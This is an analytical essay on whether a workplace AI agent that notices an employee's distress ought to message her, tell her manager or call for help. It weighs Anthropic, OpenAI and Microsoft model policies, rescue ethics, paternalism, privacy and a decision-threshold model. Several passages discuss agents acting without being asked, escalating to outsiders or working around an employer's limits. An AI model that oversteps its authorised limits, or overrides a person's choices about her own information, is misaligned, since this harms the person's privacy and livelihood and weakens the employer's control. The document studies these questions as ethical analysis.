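Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, and these documents influence what an agent does when its employer has given it no instructions. The clearest rule on risk to life in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is that Claude should point users to emergency services or give them basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the company deploying it has instructed. That rule covers Marta in Version C, where she is the user.

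The constitution also protects people who aren't users. When what users or the deploying company want conflicts with other people's wellbeing, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break safety codes. If Marta's manager asked Claude to search her messages for signs of mental illness, that principle would give Claude a reason to refuse, as would the value the constitution places on privacy.

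But a contractor who follows the safety codes has no particular duty to check on the neighbours. Anthropic distinguishes between Claude causing harm and Claude intervening unasked to prevent harm, and it wants many limits on the second. It holds Claude's uninstructed actions to a higher standard than its instructed ones. For now, it also wants Claude to rule out reporting serious human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough. Marta has done nothing wrong, so a call for help wouldn't be whistleblowing, but the same doubts about judgement apply.

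Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, since a model may apply a rule badly in a situation nobody anticipated, and it reserves absolute prohibitions for a few high-stakes behaviours. It acknowledges that rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test. An employer that wants to know beforehand what Claude would do about Marta's remark in Version B will have to test Claude or tell it what to do.

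### What OpenAI and Microsoft tell their models

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, which includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company has the goal of benefiting humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to prevent serious harm to "users or others", but it also instructed models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

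OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

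Marta's remark in Version B is a good example of a situation that an agent's instructions don't cover. Concern for her is a reason to ask what she meant, but respect for her agency is a reason to leave her alone unless she wants to talk. Asking her privately might satisfy both, but telling her manager would be much harder to reconcile with her agency. OpenAI resolved a similar conflict in Trusted Contact by having the user agree to the alert in advance.

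Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft, released for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page code focuses on keeping people in control and is meant to guide model development from 2027. Under the code, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. If Marta's employer had barred its agent from contacting outsiders, a model that followed this principle wouldn't look for another way to reach her sister, however alarming Marta's messages were.

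### When the distressed colleague isn't the user

These principles are clearest when one person is talking to a model, but a team channel has no single user. Marta is a user on Monday, when she asks the agent for a chart, but a third party on Tuesday, when the agent happens to read her remark about the spring review. Her need for help is the same on both days, but the rule about emergency information clearly applies only on Monday.

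The principles on third parties give the agent good reasons not to harm Marta or expose her, and the limits on acting unasked give it a reason to stay quiet. Neither specifies how strong the signs of danger must be before the agent should speak on Tuesday, or whom it should speak to. The case for silence is even stronger in Version A.

The employer can fill this gap with standing instructions. It could tell the agent to answer Marta privately if she brings up her distress, to keep what she says out of channels and calendars, and to contact a named person outside her line of management only if she describes an immediate danger. The employer would then need to test the agent in those situations, including one where a manager keeps asking why the slides are late.

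## The arguments for and against acting

Before an employer can write standing instructions for its agent, it has to decide what it wants the agent to do about someone like Marta. The organisations in the earlier cases made very different choices.

| Case | Who is told | Did the person agree? | What triggers action | What help follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET | The veteran's clinician | No, though veterans had sought care | A very high risk score from health records | A review of care and a call |
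| Mood-detecting software | The worker or her manager, depending on the product | Sometimes, perhaps under pressure | Patterns in messages, voices or movement | Whatever the employer arranges |
| Samaritans Radar | Any follower who signed up | No | A phrase in a public tweet | Whatever the follower offers |
| Facebook | Its reviewers, sometimes the police | No | A flagged post or video | Helpline numbers or a welfare check |
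| Trusted Contact | Reviewers, then someone the user chose | Yes, in advance | A conversation that suggests a risk of suicide | A friend or relative checks in |
| US telephone programme | Care managers outside the employer | Yes, by answering questions | High scores on two questionnaires | Treatment and follow-up calls |
| Japan's Stress Check | The worker, and her employer if she asks for an interview | Yes | A high questionnaire score | A doctor's interview, on request |
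| Montreal police | A supervisor or colleague, then a counsellor | Usually, to the referral | A change in behaviour or a remark | A talk, counselling, lighter duties |

Of these, only the telephone programme has shown a benefit in a randomised trial, and it supplied treatment.

### The duty to rescue

The case for acting starts from the idea that you should save someone from serious harm if you can do so with little sacrifice. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". In his example, summarised in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, a passer-by should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it means getting muddy clothes.

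Singer's principle is very demanding because it requires people to help until the sacrifice becomes comparable to the harm. In 1998, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a milder Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when a slight or even moderate sacrifice would prevent it. Scanlon also takes into account the efforts someone has already made, so nobody has to keep rescuing people without limit.

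Both principles are hard to apply to an AI agent. Sending Marta a helpline number requires no sacrifice from the agent, which could imply that it must respond to every sign of trouble. If the agent tells Marta's manager, however, Marta would bear most of the harm, whereas the passer-by muddies his own clothes. Singer's wording is broad enough to count Marta's losses. Scanlon's principle concerns what the rescuer gives up, so it doesn't justify risking someone else's job.

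The passer-by can also see that the child is drowning. In Version A, the agent can't tell whether anyone needs rescuing.

Some philosophers limit the duty further. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* traces it to a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim. *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001) separates a perfect duty to rescue, which binds on each occasion, from an imperfect duty to help the needy, which leaves some choice about whom to help and how. Version C comes close to a physical encounter, since Marta has written to the agent that evening and told nobody else. Searching 10,000 people's messages for signs of illness is much more like looking for people in need. An employer could meet an imperfect duty to them by paying for good counselling instead.

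In *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, Davis (2024) defends the minimalist view that people have no obligation to contribute to aid unless they have voluntarily taken one on. He is writing about distant strangers, but an employer has chosen to hire its staff, so even on his view it may owe them something.

### Whom the duty binds

It isn't clear that an AI agent can have duties. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a dispute among legal scholars. Some would treat AI agents as "legal actors" with duties of their own, while Lior would hold the developer or maker accountable instead.

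An employer doesn't have to wait for an answer, because people decide how the agent behaves. Anyone who gives thousands of workers a system that answers private messages at all hours can foresee that one of them will eventually write what Marta writes in Version C. The employer can prepare at little cost by choosing an outside counselling service, naming an emergency contact and testing the agent's replies. If the duty to rescue binds anyone before the crisis, it binds the employer and the developer who sets the agent's default behaviour.

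The duty can also fall on the people the agent tells. If it alerts Tomas at midnight that Marta may be in danger, he can't easily go back to sleep, even though he has no training and may not have her address.

In Version B, nine colleagues have already read Marta's remark about the spring review. Singer's principle applies even when many other people could help. Asking her what she meant would take any of them a minute, so none of them can use the others, or the agent, as an excuse for not asking.

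### Proposals for AI companies

Lawyers have begun to ask whether AI companies should have a duty like the one many US therapists have. In the *Tarasoff* case, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and 17 more permit therapists to disclose threats.

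Lior wants a narrow version of this duty for AI companies and sees reasons to extend it to self-harm, perhaps by warning relatives or a contact named by the user. She cites a lawsuit against Google, which alleges that the company's systems flagged a man's account 38 times in five weeks before his death and that Google never restricted it. She also acknowledges that there would be many false positives, and that a broad duty might lead companies to watch their users more closely, or to stop monitoring them so that they could say they didn't know.

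VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* supports a duty to report that arises only after software flags a user and people review the case. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh worries about how many cars, speakers and other "smart" products the law might then require to report on their users.

OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself, a distinction the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended in 1859. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that the company might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm. According to the more recent *Our commitment to community safety*, the company still notifies police of imminent and credible risks to others, and in some sensitive cases it may contact whoever is best placed to help. Under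 that policy, Marta's message would not lead to a police visit.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a legal standard under which agents themselves should describe a planned act and get confirmation before doing anything that is irreversible or affects a third party. This works well in Version C, where Marta is the user and can say no. But it doesn't protect her if her manager is the user and asks the agent to send HR a note about her, because then the manager gives the confirmation.

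OpenAI's Model Spec now includes care among its five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. That would cover Marta even when someone else is the user, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should speak to her. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking rules conflicted. Those rules were mostly prohibitions, so inaction was usually safe, but it would be a poor default for an agent that has just read Marta's message in Version C.

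### Paternalism

One objection to escalating without Marta's agreement is that it would be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* applies the term only when the sole reason for interfering is to benefit the person. Telling HR about Marta without asking her could qualify, but sending her a helpline number hardly interferes with her. If the company's real purpose is to protect itself from a lawsuit, it can't claim to be acting for her good.

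*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two liberal objections to paternalism. The first is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run, and the second is that it violates a right to autonomy, whatever its results. Better evidence about outcomes could answer the first objection but not the second.

Mill allowed an exception. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and a bystander can't warn him because they don't share a language, the bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows of the danger. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into what he called soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice isn't substantially voluntary, or to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist would sometimes override even an informed, voluntary choice.

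Soft paternalism can justify intervening in a suicidal crisis if the crisis impairs the person's ability to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument that, because we all know we could become depressed, we would all accept brief interventions to find out whether a suicidal person is depressed and to try to treat the depression. This is plausible, but it covers only brief interventions for assessment and treatment, and few people would agree in advance to a lasting note in their employer's files.

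A suicidal thought also doesn't show that Marta can't make any decisions. Depression may distort her view of whether life is worth living but leave her able to judge that her manager gossips. The bystander in Mill's example uses force only because he can't talk to the man. The agent can talk to Marta, so by the same reasoning it should ask her first. That reasoning would support calling for help without her consent if she described an immediate danger and then stopped answering.

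Arneson argues in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg made the best available case against hard paternalism and that this case fails. Even if Arneson is right, the interference still has to do the person some good, and a report to Marta's manager might not.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

An agent can break a confidence even when it passes on something that was already public, although Samaritans defended Radar on the grounds that the information was public. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, offers an explanation. On her theory, people share information in a particular setting, such as a clinic or a school, and each setting has norms about where that information may go. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, distinguishes norms about what it is appropriate to reveal from norms about passing it on. Bit by Bit's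 *Privacy* contrasts a doctor who shares a patient's records with another doctor, which few patients mind, with a doctor who sells them to a marketing company.

Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* lists five things that define a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. In Version C, an agent that tells Marta's manager changes the recipient and breaks the terms. In Version B, the manager could already read the remark, so the recipient may be the same, but the sender and the type of information have changed.

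The theory behind this objection can also support some new flows of information. Most people would accept, for example, that an ambulance dispatcher may learn where a person in immediate danger is. The harder problem is that workplace agents are too new to have settled norms. One worker may treat the agent as a notebook, another as a friend and a third as a company form. An employer can reduce the confusion by telling staff, before anyone confides in the agent, who can read their messages and when it would contact someone.

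### Divided loyalty

Under the law of agency, someone who acts on another's behalf owes that person loyalty. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) argue that computer scientists have thought too little about whom an AI agent should be loyal to, and about the third parties it deals with. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that an AI agent has at least two masters, the organisation that produced it and the user. A workplace agent has a third, the employer.

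Marta and her employer both want her to be well, but their interests diverge if she is thinking of suing over her workload or if the company is choosing whom to lay off. The same agent might comfort her at night and help her manager draft her performance review the next morning.

Occupational health nurses face a similar conflict, but their profession limits what they may report. An agent has no profession, so its limits have to come from its configuration and from restrictions on who can open its transcripts.

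Slavkovik and colleagues outline a procedure for agents to report wrongdoing by the organisation that makes or deploys them. It includes authorised channels, checks on whether the claim holds up, and protection against false reports. Reports normally go first to the organisation's compliance staff, but can go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter is urgent or the internal step fails. They treat disclosures about a user separately, as exceptions to confidentiality. For Marta, it would make more sense to start with someone outside the company, because her employer is the party most able to hurt her.

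### Fewer people looking out for Marta

An agent that watches for distress could make human colleagues less attentive. Nobody seems to have measured this, but a small effect on each person could add up. Suppose each of Marta's nine colleagues has a 20% chance of asking what she meant in Version B, independently of the others. The chance that at least one asks is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. If each colleague's chance falls to 5% because they assume the agent is dealing with it, the chance that at least one asks falls to 37%.

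An agent that noticed and responded half the time would bring that back to only 68%. It would have to respond 79% of the time to make up for the colleagues who stopped asking. These figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another. A worker on a team where nobody ever asks would lose nothing. The agent could also prompt people instead of replacing them, for example by helping Tomas work out what to say.

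### A threshold for acting

The remaining objection is false alarms. Only about 0.1% of suicide flags on ordinary staff would be correct, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that frequent false positives can cause "alarm fatigue", in which people stop responding to alerts. But how many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does.

Doctors have a rule for this, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out. Let p be the probability that the need is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. On average, acting brings a gain of p × B and a loss of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

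p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The table applies the rule to three responses, using invented values. A real need means immediate danger for the police visit, but for the other two responses it means distress that someone could relieve.

| Response | B | C | Act if p is above | If C doubles | If B doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private message | 50 | 1 | 2% | 4% | 1% |
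| Telling a manager | 50 | 20 | 29% | 44% | 17% |
| Police visit | 100 | 300 | 75% | 86% | 60% |

The thresholds depend only on the ratio of B to C, which people will disagree about. Someone who values a saved life at 3,000 on this scale, and is sure that a visit would save it, would send the police at a probability of 9%. The low threshold for a private message is less sensitive to such disagreement, because it stays below 10% as long as the harm of a mistaken message is less than a ninth of the benefit of a needed one.

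The mediocre distress detector described earlier flagged 2,500 of 10,000 staff and was right about 700 of them, or 28%. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study of US veterans, recommends judging such tools by net benefit, which is the value of the true positives minus the harm of the false ones. If each true positive is worth 50 and each mistaken message does 1 unit of harm, messaging everyone flagged would give 700 × 50 − 1,800 × 1, a gain of 33,200. If a mistaken report to a manager does 20 units of harm, telling managers instead would give 700 × 50 − 1,800 × 20, a loss of 1,000. Reducing that 20 to 19 would turn the loss into a gain of 800, so numbers like these are a poor basis for a close decision.

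If suicide flags are right 0.1% of the time, even a private message would fail the 2% test. It would pass only if acting on a correct flag did about 1,000 times as much good as acting on a wrong one did harm. That ratio isn't absurd when a life is at stake. In US primary care, safety plans and telephone calls were worth their cost at 0.07%. If that figure is read as a threshold of this kind, it implies a ratio of about 1,400. For suicide attempts, Seyedsalehi and Fazel give a figure of 0.8%, which implies a ratio of 124.

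However, B can't be the full value of a life unless the response is certain to save it. For cases where the "need" is the very outcome that the response should prevent, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a different rule:

lowest risk worth acting on = harm of the response ÷ share of bad outcomes it prevents

Suppose a call from an employer does each recipient harm equal to one ten-thousandth of a death. If such calls prevent one suicide in ten, they are worthwhile when the recipient's risk of suicide is above 0.1%. If they prevent one in a hundred, the threshold rises to 1%. Nobody knows the true share for a workplace agent, and the evaluations of REACH VET couldn't show that even a clinician's call prevents deaths. Djulbegovic and colleagues let the patient decide how heavily to weigh the harm. Marta should likewise decide this for herself, and an employer may misjudge what she would choose.

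### What the rule leaves out

The threshold rule compares acting with doing nothing, but the agent usually has several options. In the table, telling a manager brings the same benefit as a private message but does more harm if the colleague doesn't need help, so the message is better unless the need is certain. A police visit is better than doing nothing when the probability of need is above 75%, but better than a private message only when it is above 86%.

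Asking a question also produces information. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. In Marta's case, the closest equivalent to a test is asking her whether something is wrong.

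Effects on trust need an extra term. If staff learn that the agent reports people, some will stop confiding in it, and they will do so even if the report was justified. Call that cost T. Because the employer pays it whether or not the need was real, the rule becomes:

p > (C + T) ÷ (B + C)

With T at 15, the threshold for telling a manager rises from 29% to 50%. If T is as large as B, no probability is high enough.

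Rights are harder to include in the rule. Someone who believes that Marta has a right to decide who knows about her health won't accept that a large enough benefit to her overrides it, just as a doctor may not lie to a patient merely because the lie would help. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. A company could satisfy it by gaining legal protection while Marta lost her privacy, unless B and C count only what happens to her and other workers.

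### Applying the arguments to Marta

In Version A, the agent's chance of being right might at best be 28%, the same as the distress detector's. A private message would reveal that the agent had been studying Marta's hours, and with T at 15 the threshold for sending one rises from 2% to 31%. The duty to rescue is also weakest in this version, since nobody knows that she is in trouble. Any claim that her judgement is impaired is weakest here too. It would be better to leave Marta alone and deal with the schedule.

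The case for asking a question is stronger in Version B. If one such remark in 20 came from someone in serious distress, which is only a guess, the 5% probability would be high enough to justify a private message but far too low to justify a report to her manager. Asking would also do little damage to trust, because she made the remark openly and a reader would naturally wonder what she meant. It would still be best for a colleague to ask her, especially if the agent can reply only in front of the whole team. Once someone has asked, a second question from the agent adds almost nothing, so the benefit (B) falls and the threshold rises.

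In Version C, Marta is almost certainly in distress, and the agent should answer her with care, ask whether she is in danger now and offer to help her reach someone. Applied mechanically, the rule would also favour telling her manager, because the probability that she is in distress is well above 29%. That result assumes that telling the manager is worth 50 to her when her distress is real. If she would lose her job and stop confiding in anyone as a result, that value (B) is negative, and telling the manager is not justified at any probability.

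Whether to send the police depends on how likely she is to be in immediate danger, and not everyone who thinks about suicide is. If she answers that she is safe tonight and would like to speak to a counsellor, the agent has no good reason to override her. If she describes an immediate danger and then stops replying, the danger is much more likely, the agent can no longer ask her, and even a soft paternalist would call for help. The employer should already have arranged for someone who can find her address at any hour.
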